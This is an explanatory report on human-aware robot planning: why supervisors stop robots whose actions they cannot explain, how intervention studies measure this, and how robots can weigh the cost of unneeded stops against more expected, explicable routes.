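# Why human supervisors stop robots they do not understand, and what it costs

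## The supervisor, the robot and their two models of the task

A robot that plans and carries out its own work usually does so for a person who sets the goal and is responsible for the result. The person can watch the robot and stop it if its behaviour looks wrong, which guards against the robot's mistakes. But behaviour can also look wrong because the person lacks a fact that the robot has, and stopping the robot then interrupts work that would have turned out fine. A robot that can predict such stops has a reason to choose plans that look right over more efficient ones.

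Most research on this problem belongs to human-aware planning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a robot considers a person's beliefs and expectations when it chooses what to do. Much of the work and most of the vocabulary come from one group at Arizona State University and its former members.

### Who does what

Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, reduce the situation to one robot and one supervisor. The robot does all of the work, but the supervisor is responsible for its reaching the goal. Before each task, she decides whether to watch. If she watches and sees the robot doing something she did not expect, her only control is to stop it. She cannot redirect it onto another route or take over the work.

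*Human-Aware Planning Revisited* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati) describes a robot searching a damaged building while a commander directs the operation from outside. The commander's map predates the disaster, but the robot can detect where fallen walls have closed some paths and opened others. It may have good reason not to report every change, because the commander has the rest of the operation to run and too many messages would overwhelm her. So she sets the goal and leaves the route to the robot, which has the better view of the building. The gap between what she knows and what the robot has on its map is a large part of why she lets it plan.

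### Plans, costs and models

In planning research, a model of a task consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a set of facts that hold at a given moment, such as "the robot is in the corridor" or "the door is locked". The goal is the set of facts that must hold at the end of the task. Each action has preconditions (the facts that must hold before the robot can perform it), effects (the facts it makes true or false) and a cost. For example, unlocking a door has the precondition that the robot is holding the key and the effect that the door is unlocked.

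A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, with one proviso that matters a good deal later. If π stands for a plan and M for a model, then

C(π, M) = the sum of the costs of the actions in π, if π reaches the goal in M; otherwise ∞.

A sequence of moves has infinite cost in a model if it cannot work there, for example because it sends the robot through a door that is locked in that model. A plan's cost therefore depends on the model, and the same plan can have a low cost in one model and an infinite cost in another.

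A robot and its supervisor each have a model of the task. The robot plans from its model, and the lowest-cost plan in that model is the optimal plan. The supervisor's model is what she believes about the robot and its task. From it she forms the expected plan, which is the one she thinks the robot should follow.

Researchers often take the expected plan to be the optimal plan in the supervisor's model. This is convenient, but it makes the fairly strong assumption that she can solve the planning problem perfectly in her head, which is plausible for a short walk across a floor plan and much less so for a task with dozens of interlocking steps. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) noted in *Explicability?*, a taxonomy of the field's terms, that almost all the work they surveyed assumed a perfectly rational observer.

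The supervisor's model is in her head, so the robot can only work from an estimate of it. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish her actual beliefs from the robot's estimate of them, but then use one symbol for both because the estimate is all the robot has. If the estimate is inaccurate, the robot can follow what it computes to be the expected plan and still surprise her.

### Where the two models part

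In the damaged building, the supervisor and the robot have different maps. Their models match on what the robot can do and what it is for, but differ on which paths are open. Models can also differ in any other part.

The supervisor's and the robot's models can differ on the preconditions of an action. Zahedi and colleagues use a planning problem in which an astronaut watches a rover collect samples on Mars. The rover can carry soil, rock and metal at once, but the astronaut thinks it must empty its store before taking each new sample. She therefore expects unloading steps that the rover does not need, and when it skips them, it seems to her to be attempting something it cannot do.

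Sometimes the supervisor is wrong about how well the robot can perform an action. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes with a sharp, precisely calculated movement. Given the car's sensors and steering, this may be the best manoeuvre available, but a passenger may find it reckless because she assumes the car drives about as well as she does.

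The two models can also differ about the robot's goal. A floor manager watching an office robot may think it delivers either coffee or mail, when this time it has gone to empty the bins.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) applies the two-model set-up to robots that a user guides one action at a time. The robot's model consists of a fixed store of general knowledge about objects and actions, a changing record of which objects are where, and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects. The user has a mental model of the world and of the robot's abilities. This shared control is a closer partnership than supervision, but the trouble still comes from differences between the two models.

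### The coffee example

The rest of this report uses one simple example, in which a robot must bring coffee to a room. The robot's map shows a 6-step route. The supervisor's map shows that route as impassable, and the only route she can see takes 12 steps. The figures come from one task in a user study that Zahedi and colleagues published in 2023.

| Plan | Cost in the robot's model | Cost in the supervisor's model |
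|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6 | ∞ |
| Long route | 12 | 12 |

The long route works in both models and takes the same effort in each. The models differ only on the short route. In the robot's model, it is the optimal plan and takes half the effort of the long one. In the supervisor's model, it is impossible, because at some point the robot would have to pass through something solid. If she watched the robot set off that way, it would look to her like a plain error.

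Surprise can be milder than this. In another task from the same study, the supervisor's map allowed both routes, with a cost of 13 for the one she expected and 19 for the one the robot preferred. A robot on the second route would look wasteful to her, but she could see that it would reach its destination.

### Explicable, legible, predictable

A plan is more explicable the closer it is to the plan the observer expects, and it is perfectly explicable when the distance between them is zero. Researchers measure this distance in several ways, often as the difference in cost between the two plans. In the coffee example, the long route is perfectly explicable and the short route is about as inexplicable as a plan can be.

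In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) define legible motion as motion that lets an observer quickly and confidently infer the robot's goal. Their example is a robot hand reaching for one of two objects, a green one and a red one. If the hand goes straight for the green object, it moves as expected, but early in the reach it could be heading for either. If it swings out to the side, away from the red object, the path is odd, but the observer knows the target almost at once. In their user studies, exaggerating the motion beyond a certain point confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing.

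"Predictable" is the awkward term of the three because its meaning has shifted. Dragan and Srinivasa use it for motion that matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, which is very nearly what planning researchers now call explicable. In the 2018 taxonomy, Chakraborti and colleagues use it more narrowly, for a plan whose opening steps leave little doubt about the remaining ones. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) apply this narrower sense at each moment, to how well the observer can guess the robot's next action or the next state.

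In the narrower sense, a robot's behavior can be explicable without being predictable, or the reverse. Suppose there were two 12-step ways round to the room. Either would be explicable, but neither would be predictable, because at the start the supervisor could not tell which one the robot would take. Now suppose the robot has entered the short passage, which has no side exits. The supervisor can foresee each of its next moves, but they are not explicable to her because she thinks they end at a wall.

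The focus here is on explicability because its usual definition allows for a supervisor who is wrong about the robot's task without knowing it, such as one with an outdated map. The standard definitions of legibility and predictability do not. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) compares what the three definitions assume about the observer. For legibility, she is considering several possible descriptions of the robot, including the true one. For predictability, she has a single, correct description. For explicability, she also has a single description, but it may be wrong.

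The explicability of a robot's behavior can also change while the supervisor watches. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. Its behavior makes sense until the last action. A strange first step can also make sense a few steps later. A supervisor who can stop the robot at any step is judging an unfinished plan, and her opinion of it may change by the end.

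### Surprising and wrong

A plan is explicable to the extent that it fits the supervisor's beliefs, but whether it will work depends on the world. A robot can therefore surprise its supervisor with a plan that works, or fail while doing what she expects.

Researchers who study robot failures draw much the same distinction. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), which concerns errors in conversations between people and robots, distinguishes between behavior that deviates from what the designers intended and behavior that deviates from the user's mental model of how the system should behave. In *RFM-HRI*, a study of robotic hospital carts, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) add that users can perceive the second kind of failure while the hardware and software are working correctly.

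*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), a review of the field, defines failure to include actual failures, perceived failures and unexpected behaviour. It does so because there is evidence that people sometimes read deliberate but unexpected behaviour as a mistake. That definition is sensible for studying what users experience, but it is unsuitable for deciding whether a supervisor needed to stop the robot, because it groups necessary stops with unnecessary ones.

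Here, a robot's behaviour is sound if it would reach the goal safely, and faulty otherwise. Either kind may or may not match what the supervisor expects, which gives four cases.

| | Expected by the supervisor | Unexpected by the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | The robot takes the 12-step route. She has no reason to stop it. | The robot takes the 6-step route, which is in fact open. If she stops it, that is an unneeded stop. |
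| **Faulty** | The robot makes a mistake that she would have made too. She lets it continue. | The robot heads for a passage that really is impassable. If she stops it, she is right to. |

An unneeded stop, or false positive, interrupts behaviour that would have reached the goal safely. A stop in the top left cell would also count, but a supervisor has little reason to stop a robot that is doing just what she expected, so the unneeded stops that matter are in the top right cell.

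Cases in the bottom left cell are easy to overlook because nobody raises an alarm. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) describes a likely example. Participants watched videos of a robot handling objects and described what had happened, and 307 of 326 agreed with the experimenters on whether the robot had succeeded. Most of the disagreement was about one video, in which the robot put a reusable thermos in the trash. The experimenters had classed this as a mistake, but some viewers apparently thought the robot was doing its job, presumably because they took the thermos for rubbish.

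A supervisor watching a robot can tell whether it is doing what she expects, but not whether its action is right for the task. A robot taking a clever short cut and a robot with a corrupted map may make the same turn at the same corner, and both turns are wrong according to her own model.

The robot's model does not determine which row a case belongs in either, because that model can also be wrong. Zahedi and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that it is correct, though they acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. Under that assumption, a robot that follows a plan from its model will reach its goal, so every stop is unnecessary and the bottom row of the table is empty. The people who played supervisor in their experiment had no guarantee that the robot's model was correct. They were told in their instructions that the robot might be sensing or believing something they did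 not, but that this was "not necessarily true".

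## When and why a supervisor steps in

When a robot does something unexpected, its supervisor has to decide whether to stop it without knowing how the task would end. Stopping the robot guarantees that it won't finish the task. If she lets it continue, it may reach the goal, or it may fail and she will have to answer for the result. A reasonable choice depends on how likely failure seems and how much each outcome matters.

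### The stop as a bet

Zahedi and colleagues assigned points to these outcomes in their user study. A participant who watched the robot earned 100 points if it reached its goal and lost 200 if it failed. If she stopped it, she earned 50 points, regardless of what it would have done next.

Let p be the probability of failure as she judges it. On average, letting the robot run is worth

100(1 − p) − 200p = 100 − 300p.

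Stopping the robot is worth 50. Letting it continue is worth the same on average when its chance of failing is 1/6 (about 17%), so a supervisor who wants the highest average score should stop it whenever she thinks the chance is higher than that.

The threshold is low because she gains more from a needed stop than she loses from an unneeded one. If she stops a robot unnecessarily, she earns 50 points instead of 100, a loss of 50. If the stop was needed, she earns 50 instead of losing 200, a gain of 250, so one needed stop makes up for five unneeded ones. A high share of unneeded stops is therefore not in itself a sign of bad judgement. If every robot she stopped had exactly a 1/6 chance of failing, five in six of her stops would be unneeded, and she would still break even.

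More generally, if reaching the goal is worth g points, a failure loses f points and a stop is worth s points, the threshold is (g − s)/(g + f). If a failure had lost only 20 points in the study, the threshold would have been 50/120, or about 42%.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give a homely example of how the stakes matter. A robot arm is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter, and a person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. Their work concerns robots that learn from people who take over the controls, so the person's alternative is to act herself. In their model, she compares the action she would take with what she expects the robot to do:

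probability of stepping in = Φ(value of her action − expected value of the robot's action − c).

The value of an action is how well things should turn out after it, and c is the effort of taking over. The function Φ converts the result into a probability, so the supervisor becomes gradually more likely to step in as the robot's expected action falls further short of her own.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with 10 people who supervised a robot arm as it tried to fit a block through a matching hole. The participants intervened at a rate of roughly 30–40%. The model predicted when they would intervene better than both a neural network trained on data from earlier rounds and a rule that always predicted no intervention. But Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the supervisor has an accurate idea of how the robot will behave, which they list as a limitation. This assumption does not hold for a supervisor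 with an outdated map.

There is some evidence that people weigh gains and losses in roughly this way when they have time. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked 315 people to rate what they would gain or lose from various decisions in an automated car, such as braking when the car advised it. In two further studies of 54 people each, drivers responded to the car's suggestions under different conditions. The researchers compared the drivers' choices with the best ones available, given the ratings and the accuracy of the car's advice. Drivers came close to the best choices when they had more than 3.5 seconds to decide. With less time, they made simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a possible collision whatever the car suggested. A hurried supervisor with a stop button would presumably tend to press it.

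### How an unexplained action raises the estimate

In this calculation, p is the supervisor's estimate of the robot's chance of failing, which may be quite different from the real chance. A strange action can raise her estimate even when nothing is wrong with the robot.

In the coffee example, the robot sets off on a 6-step route that the supervisor's map shows as impassable. If she is certain of her map, p is 1 and she should stop the robot. If she suspects that the robot has newer information, p is lower, but under the study's payoffs she should let it continue only if she is at least 5/6 sure that the route is open.

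Other surprises are less clear-cut, and their effect depends on how often she thinks a working robot would cause them. Suppose she believes that the robot fails on 1 task in 20, and that it makes a baffling turn in 60% of the tasks it fails but only 5% of those it completes. Out of 2,000 tasks, she would expect 100 failures, 60 of them with a baffling turn, and 1,900 successes, 95 with a baffling turn. When she sees such a turn, her estimate of the chance of failure should rise from 5% to 60/155, or about 39%, and she should stop the robot.

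Suppose the robot's map is better than hers, and it actually makes baffling turns in 20% of the tasks it completes. Then 380 successes would include such a turn, and the chance of failure after seeing one would be 60/440, or about 14%. This is below the threshold, so she should let the robot continue. The robot is the same in both calculations, but her estimate of 5% was wrong. She did not know that her map was out of date, so she had no reason to expect many surprises from a robot that was working properly.

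Her opinion of the robot before the surprise matters too. If she had thought it failed on only 1 task in 100, the same turn would have raised her estimate to about 11%, even with the mistaken 5%. Zahedi and colleagues assume a similar pattern in their planning model, where a supervisor stops the robot earlier if she trusts it less or the plan is more unexpected. They do not derive this pattern from the payoffs.

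The calculation also treats the decision as a one-time choice. In practice, she can often wait a few steps to see whether the robot's behaviour starts to make sense. Waiting is useful as long as she can still prevent the failure, and the studies below show that experienced supervisors do it.

### The reasons people give

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people working with a web agent, a program that uses a language model to click, type and navigate on websites. Each person completed ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing, which gave 400 recorded runs. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over. On the set tasks, the agent performed an average of 7.1 steps and the user 1.6.

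Many users stepped in to correct errors, such as when the agent clicked on the wrong item, acted too early or kept repeating a useless action. Others stepped in because the agent was not doing what they wanted. Sometimes it had ignored an instruction, such as a price limit, but sometimes the user had never given the instruction. People who asked for toothpaste, for example, might not mention a brand until they saw the agent choosing a different one. These users knew something the agent didn't, so they were justified in stopping it even though its choice fitted the request.

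Users also helped the agent with difficult pages, such as those with drop-down menus or captchas. Some took over before anything had gone wrong, especially if a mistake would be impossible to undo or if earlier errors had forced them to repeat the task. Failure is worse when a mistake can't be undone, which lowers the threshold for stepping in, and earlier errors raise the user's estimate of p. Either can lead a user to stop the agent when the current step looks fine.

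These reasons come largely from the users, so we cannot tell from them how many of the interventions were necessary. A user who mistook a sound action for an error would also have reported correcting an error.

People also differed greatly in how often they stepped in. Guo and colleagues sorted their 20 users into four groups. "Hands-off" users let the agent work alone, and "hands-on" users intervened often. "Collaborative" users made brief corrections and handed control back, while "takeover" users seldom stepped in but tended to finish the task themselves when they did. The researchers chose the number of groups themselves, so the groups are convenient descriptions more than types found in the data.

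The most accurate language model trained to predict each intervention was right on 85.3% of steps. A rule that always predicted no intervention would have scored the same, because interventions were rare. Unlike that rule, the model identified some interventions, but only about 22% of them. This is a problem for planning methods that need the robot to know when it will be stopped. Zahedi and colleagues, for example, assume that the robot can look up when the supervisor is likely to stop it, given the supervisor's trust level and the plan.

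### Stalling and experience

Supervisors often step in because a robot seems to have stopped making progress. The participants in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) judged this mainly by whether the robot stood still, slowed down or returned to areas it had already explored.

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied how experience affects the response to such cues. They showed 27 people a simulated robot exploring four tunnel systems. Participants could intervene once in each system by marking a point for the robot to drive to. Until they intervened, they all saw the same recorded behaviour, including a planned failure.

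The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 participants with moderate experience and the 5 with substantial experience. Novices mentioned obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was stuck near a wall. More experienced participants gave the robot time. One reported waiting 10–20 seconds because the robot sometimes recovered by itself. Another stepped in but later thought the robot might have recovered "if I had been more patient". The statistical test for this difference in timing appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them, so the result is less certain than reported.

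Jiang and colleagues then ran the simulation forward to measure each intervention's effect. After a novice's intervention, the robot did not explore significantly more ground than it did alone. In one of the four tunnel systems, where the robot kept moving until late in the task, it did better alone than with human help. Yet the novices who rated their confidence averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the most experienced group's 6.8.

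*Q-OIL* (2026) also found that people stepped in when progress stalled. Eight people who were used to operating robots remotely supervised one while it learned three simulated tasks. Their actions were better than the robot's on a reference measure of action quality in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, so a person can be right that a robot is stuck and still choose a worse action.

Experienced supervisors sometimes step in more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news report from February 2026, describes the AI company Anthropic's study of its own coding agent. Experienced users let the agent work for long periods without approving each step, but interrupted it more often during complex tasks. They may have been better at noticing problems, or they may have stepped in because they no longer checked each step beforehand.

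### Drivers who take over from a working car

Drivers sometimes take over from an automated car even when it is making steady progress and has not asked for help. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, cite recordings of everyday driving that suggest these voluntary takeovers happen about once every four miles. Earlier studies linked them to a loss of trust when the car's driving style differs from the driver's own.

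Zhong and colleagues recruited 48 people for a driving simulator experiment. Each person first drove manually so the researchers could record how they followed another car. The participants then rode in an automated car with an aggressive style and one with a conservative style, and they could take control at any time by pressing a button. In the 48 automated drives analyzed, participants took control 34 times, 19 times from the conservative style and 15 times from the aggressive one.

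The researchers explain the takeovers with a model in which distrust builds up over time. At each moment,

new distrust = old distrust + d × U + random noise.

Here, U measures how far the car's behaviour differs from the driver's own. It combines differences in the gap to the car ahead and in relative speed with a measure of how late the car is running. The factor d is how quickly the driver responds to these differences. She takes over when her distrust reaches her personal limit. A difference too small to justify a takeover by itself can therefore lead to one if it lasts.

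U is never negative in this model, so good driving does not reduce distrust. Apart from the noise, distrust can only grow, and a driver would eventually take over from any car that drove differently from her. This simplification may be reasonable for a three-minute drive, but is hard to believe for a long journey. Zhong and colleagues also fitted the model to the takeovers they observed, so the fit is not an independent test of whether distrust builds up this way.

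Some of these takeovers may have been justified. Participants received a bonus for arriving safely in under three minutes, so someone in a slow, conservative car could have had a good reason to take control.

### The supervisor's safe set

In the driving model, the person compares the car's behaviour with her own. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, propose instead that she predicts what the robot can still do. Their supervisor watches several vehicles, imagines how each could move next, and steps in when she thinks one is about to lose its last chance to avoid an obstacle. The idea draws on cognitive science research suggesting that people predict physical events by running a rough simulation in their heads.

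A vehicle that moves at a constant speed and can only steer has plenty of room to turn away from a distant obstacle, but when it is very close, even its sharpest turn will not prevent a crash. The safe set contains every state (the vehicle's position and heading) from which it can still avoid the obstacle.

To calculate this set, McPherson and colleagues give each state x a value V(x), which is roughly how much room the vehicle would have at its closest point to the obstacle if it steered as well as possible under the worst disturbances. If V(x) is positive, the vehicle can avoid a collision. If V(x) is negative, there is no guarantee that it can. The boundary, where V(x) is 0, is the last moment the vehicle can safely begin to turn.

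The supervisor does not know exactly how the vehicle moves, so she has her own value function, V_S. In the experiment, the vehicles had a speed of 3 and a maximum turning rate of 1, so their tightest turn had a radius of 3. One participant's interventions best fitted a maximum turning rate of 0.75, which would give a radius of 4. A supervisor who imagines this wider turn will think the vehicle has to start turning earlier than it really has to.

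She may also want a safety margin. McPherson and colleagues call this margin μ and assume she intends to step in when V_S(x) falls to μ. Her judgement and reaction time vary, so the level at which she actually steps in is normally distributed around μ with standard deviation σ.

Unneeded stops occur in states where V_S(x) is at or below μ but V(x) is positive. The vehicle still has room to turn, but the supervisor thinks it has waited too long.

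The model assumes she errs on the side of caution, so her safe set lies entirely within the true one. If she overestimated how sharply the vehicle could turn, she might step in too late to prevent a crash.

### Learning the set from past stops

The robot cannot observe V_S directly, but it can record where the supervisor steps in. McPherson and colleagues use these records to estimate her safe set in three steps:

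1. They calculate a value function for each of a range of possible maximum turning rates.
2. For each value function, they look up the values of the states in which she intervened. The mean of these values is the best estimate of μ, and their variance is the best estimate of σ².
3. They choose the value function under which her interventions are most probable. This is a maximum-likelihood estimate.

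With n interventions and the estimated σ, the likelihood in the last step is (2πeσ²)^(−n/2). It is highest when σ is smallest, so the method searches for the value function that gives her interventions the most similar values.

As an invented example, suppose the supervisor has stopped a vehicle three times. One value function gives the states in which she stopped it values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and another gives them 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. Both sets have a mean of 1.0, but the values in the first are much closer together. The method would therefore select the first function and estimate that she tends to step in at a value of about 1.0.

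### Making a stop reliable evidence of a fault

A vehicle that uses the true safe set can follow any path until it reaches the boundary of that set, and then it turns away. This is safe if it has detected the obstacle. But it may cross the supervisor's boundary before it turns, and until it turns, it looks just like a vehicle that has not detected the obstacle.

Suppose that vehicles miss 20% of obstacles, as they did in the experiment. If working vehicles always turn later than the supervisor expects, every vehicle heading for an obstacle will cross her boundary, whether or not it has detected the obstacle, so the chance that any one of them has missed it is still 20%. But she expects a working vehicle to have turned by then, so she is almost certain that this one has missed the obstacle. As with the baffling turns, she underestimates how often a working robot will do something alarming.

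McPherson and colleagues' controller replaces the true safe set with the one learned from the supervisor, so a vehicle that has detected an obstacle turns away at the boundary of the learned set.

This prevents unneeded stops because a vehicle that has detected an obstacle turns before it leaves the supervisor's safe set. A vehicle that leaves the set must have missed the obstacle, so any stop she makes because she sees it leave is needed. She can follow the same rule as before, but in the example above, the chance that a vehicle crossing her boundary has missed the obstacle rises from 20% to 100%.

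The guarantee holds for an idealised supervisor who always steps in at the same level and whose safe set the robot has learned exactly. A real supervisor sometimes steps in a little early, while a working vehicle is still inside her set. The vehicle can allow for this by turning sooner, though it then takes a wider path around the obstacle. If it turns at μ + 2σ, the model predicts it will avoid more than 97% of the states in which she would step in.

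### Testing the safe-set model

McPherson and colleagues tested the controller with simulated vehicles on a screen. Participants first drove a vehicle for one minute to get a feel for how it moved. They then watched vehicles approach an obstacle and chose when to intervene. The researchers used these choices to estimate each person's safe set.

In the main task, each participant supervised teams of vehicles as they crossed a screen with ten obstacles. If she thought a vehicle had failed to detect an obstacle, she could remove the obstacle before the crash. Removing one lost her half as many points as a crash, so based on those two penalties alone, removal was worthwhile only if the chance of a crash was above 1/2. Each time she removed an obstacle, a new one appeared elsewhere, so she could not clear the screen.

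Each participant supervised three types of team. One used the standard safe set, calculated from the vehicles' true movement. Another used the set learned from that participant. The third used a conservative set, which treated each obstacle as twice its real size. The researchers recruited 12 people and analysed the results of 11, because they excluded anyone whose learned set was less cautious than the standard one.

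| Safe set | Mean unneeded stops per trial | Relative to standard | Relative to standard, as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 58.3% | 55.4% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 37.3% | 29.0% |

The learned set (p = 0.0328) and the conservative set (p < 0.01) both led to significantly fewer unneeded stops than the standard set. The predictions in the last column, based on participants' interventions before the main task, were fairly close to the results. The model had predicted that the learned set would leave many unneeded stops because the vehicles turned at the estimated μ, with no allowance for noise, and on average people step in before that point half of the time.

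The experiment provides good evidence that vehicles cause fewer unneeded stops when they turn earlier, but much less evidence that learning each supervisor's safe set helps. The conservative set required no information about the participant and averaged fewer unneeded stops than the learned set, though the difference was not significant. The learned set might have done better if vehicles had turned at μ + 2σ, but the researchers did not test this.

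The researchers had also expected participants to trust the vehicles more with the learned set than with the standard one, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.21). Participants also showed no significant preference for the learned set over the conservative one (p = 0.8), although the learned set allowed shorter paths for 9 of the 11 participants. The researchers suspect that people cared more about being able to tell when a vehicle had missed an obstacle than about how far it travelled. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on either measure.

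The rule for excluding participants also limits what the results can show. If a supervisor overestimates how sharply a vehicle can turn, her safe set includes states from which it will crash. Adopting her set would make the vehicle unsafe, so it would have to keep to the true boundary whatever she expected.

The safe-set model deals only with collisions, but the reasoning in the proof also applies to the coffee example. If a working robot always took the 12-step route, the supervisor would know something was wrong whenever she saw it start on the 6-step route. To give her that certainty, the robot would have to take the longer route even when the shorter one was open.

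## What an unneeded stop costs and how it limits the robot's plans

A robot that always uses the 12-step route takes 6 extra steps on every delivery to avoid being stopped on some of them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the supervisor watches and how much a stop disrupts the delivery.

### Who pays for a stop

Suppose the supervisor stops the robot 3 steps into the short route, which was in fact open. Several people may bear the costs.

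| Cost | Who pays | In the coffee example |
|---|---|---|
| Work before the stop | Whoever runs the robot | 3 steps that lead nowhere |
| The missed goal | The person who needed the result, and the supervisor who answers for it | No coffee arrives |
| Attention | The supervisor | The time she spends watching and deciding |
| Recovery | Whoever restarts or redoes the task | The robot sets out again, or someone fetches the coffee |
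| Disruption | Bystanders | People have to get round a robot standing in the corridor |

Watching a robot takes the supervisor's attention even if she never stops it. In the user study by Zahedi and colleagues, watching took about 3 minutes a round. A participant who left the robot alone could use that time to label images for 100 points, so by watching she gave up twice the 50 points she would lose by stopping a sound robot.

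*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* gives some idea of how demanding it is to watch a robot while doing other work. Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot as it explored, and also had to check the objects it detected. They rated their workload at 51.5 on a standard scale when they had to notice trouble themselves, and at 39.5 when the robot used a learned rule to decide when to alert them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, describes a similar result from ten people who supervised simulated robots while doing a memory-card task. Both the robots and the supervisors performed better when the robots asked for help only in unfamiliar or risky situations.

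Recovery also takes time. In the study with the four-legged robot, the robot took 11–14 seconds on average to return to effective exploration after an alert, depending on the alert rule. This includes the person's response time. It is only a rough guide to the time lost to an unneeded stop, because a robot that sends an alert is often already stuck.

### Takeovers that disturb other traffic

When the driver of an automated car takes over, the drivers behind may have to brake. In the driving simulator experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the typical takeovers they describe began with sharp braking and a drop in speed. The change was greater when the driver took over while the car was speeding up again after an earlier slowdown.

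To study the effect on other traffic, the researchers simulated five human-driven cars following behind the automated car, using 29 of the takeovers. They ran the simulation 3,000 times with the takeovers and 3,000 times without. The following cars started at a steady 26.2 metres per second (about 59 mph), and the researchers measured the disturbance as how far each car's speed departed from this. The takeovers substantially increased the disturbance at the automated car and made that disturbance grow much faster from one following car to the next.

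Real people made the takeovers, some perhaps with good reason, but the traffic behind them was simulated, with every following car modeled as human-driven.

One takeover might also prompt others. In *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2025) model a lane in which drivers can switch between automated and manual control, and their readiness to switch depends on whether the car ahead is automated. Manually driven cars keep longer gaps, so with the model's default gaps and a speed of 10 metres per second, a lane could carry only about 1,640 of them an hour, compared with 2,400 automated cars.

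If drivers are especially likely to take over behind a manually driven car, each takeover makes the next more likely. When Li and colleagues ran the model with speeds recorded on real roads, the lane's capacity varied by up to about 100 vehicles an hour, depending on the switching rates. They had too little data to estimate these rates, so they chose values for the comparison, and the figure only illustrates a possible effect.

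### The missing measurements

No research preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure the losses from unneeded stops in deployed robots. The nearest evidence comes from driver-assistance systems, which control a car's speed and steering while the driver supervises.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads, leaving out those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

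The takeovers did not necessarily make driving more dangerous. Drivers often take over because a gap is closing, and it can keep closing until the brakes take effect. The figures also combine needed and unneeded takeovers, so we cannot use them to measure the effect of unneeded ones.

Other researchers measure the burden on the person. *AURA* (2026), a study of robots that navigate city streets with human help, reports both the share of time under human control and the number of takeovers per unit of time. In its simulated tests, when takeovers lasted longer, there were fewer of them but the total time under human control rose, so either measure alone could mislead. Neither measure shows whether a takeover was needed.

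This distinction is hard to make outside a simulator because once the supervisor has stopped the robot, nobody finds out what it would have done. In simulation, researchers can run the same situation twice. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* replayed 40 situations with and without human help, and the robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with it. Interventions can therefore be well worthwhile, at least when the robot has asked for them.

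The evidence from real missions is less direct. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of supervised and fully autonomous robot teams in search and rescue, which found that some interventions by expert operators were unnecessary or harmful.

### The expected cost of a plan

The robot has to choose a plan before it knows whether the supervisor will watch. In the model used by Zahedi and colleagues, it knows only the monitoring rate w, which is the probability that she watches. It can then calculate

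expected cost = (1 − w) × full cost of the plan + w × cost when watched.

The full cost is the cost of all the plan's actions, plus the cost of any explanation the robot gives. If the plan is perfectly explicable, the supervisor has no reason to stop it, so it costs the same whether or not she watches. The researchers assume that she will stop any other plan at some point, in which case

cost when watched = cost of the actions before the stop + penalty for the missed goal.

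In the coffee example, suppose that she would stop the robot after 3 steps of the short route and that the penalty is 20. Both figures are illustrative. The short route then has an expected cost of

(1 − w) × 6 + w × (3 + 20) = 6 + 17w.

The long route costs 12 whatever the value of w. The two routes cost the same when 6 + 17w = 12, which gives w = 6/17, or about 0.35. If the supervisor watches more than 35% of the time, the robot should take the long route. The monitoring rates the researchers estimated from their participants were both above and below this figure.

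The time the supervisor spends watching does not affect the comparison. She decides whether to watch before she sees which way the robot goes, so watching takes the same time on either route. Losses that occur only when she stops the robot, such as recovery time or disruption to bystanders, do affect the comparison and belong in the penalty.

### How the break-even moves

More generally, let S be the cost of the short route and L the cost of the long one. If a stop comes after actions costing k and carries a penalty of P, the robot should conform when w is greater than

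(L − S) / (k + P − S).

The table gives this break-even for the coffee example.

| Penalty | Stop after 1 step | Stop after 3 steps | Stop after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never conform | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

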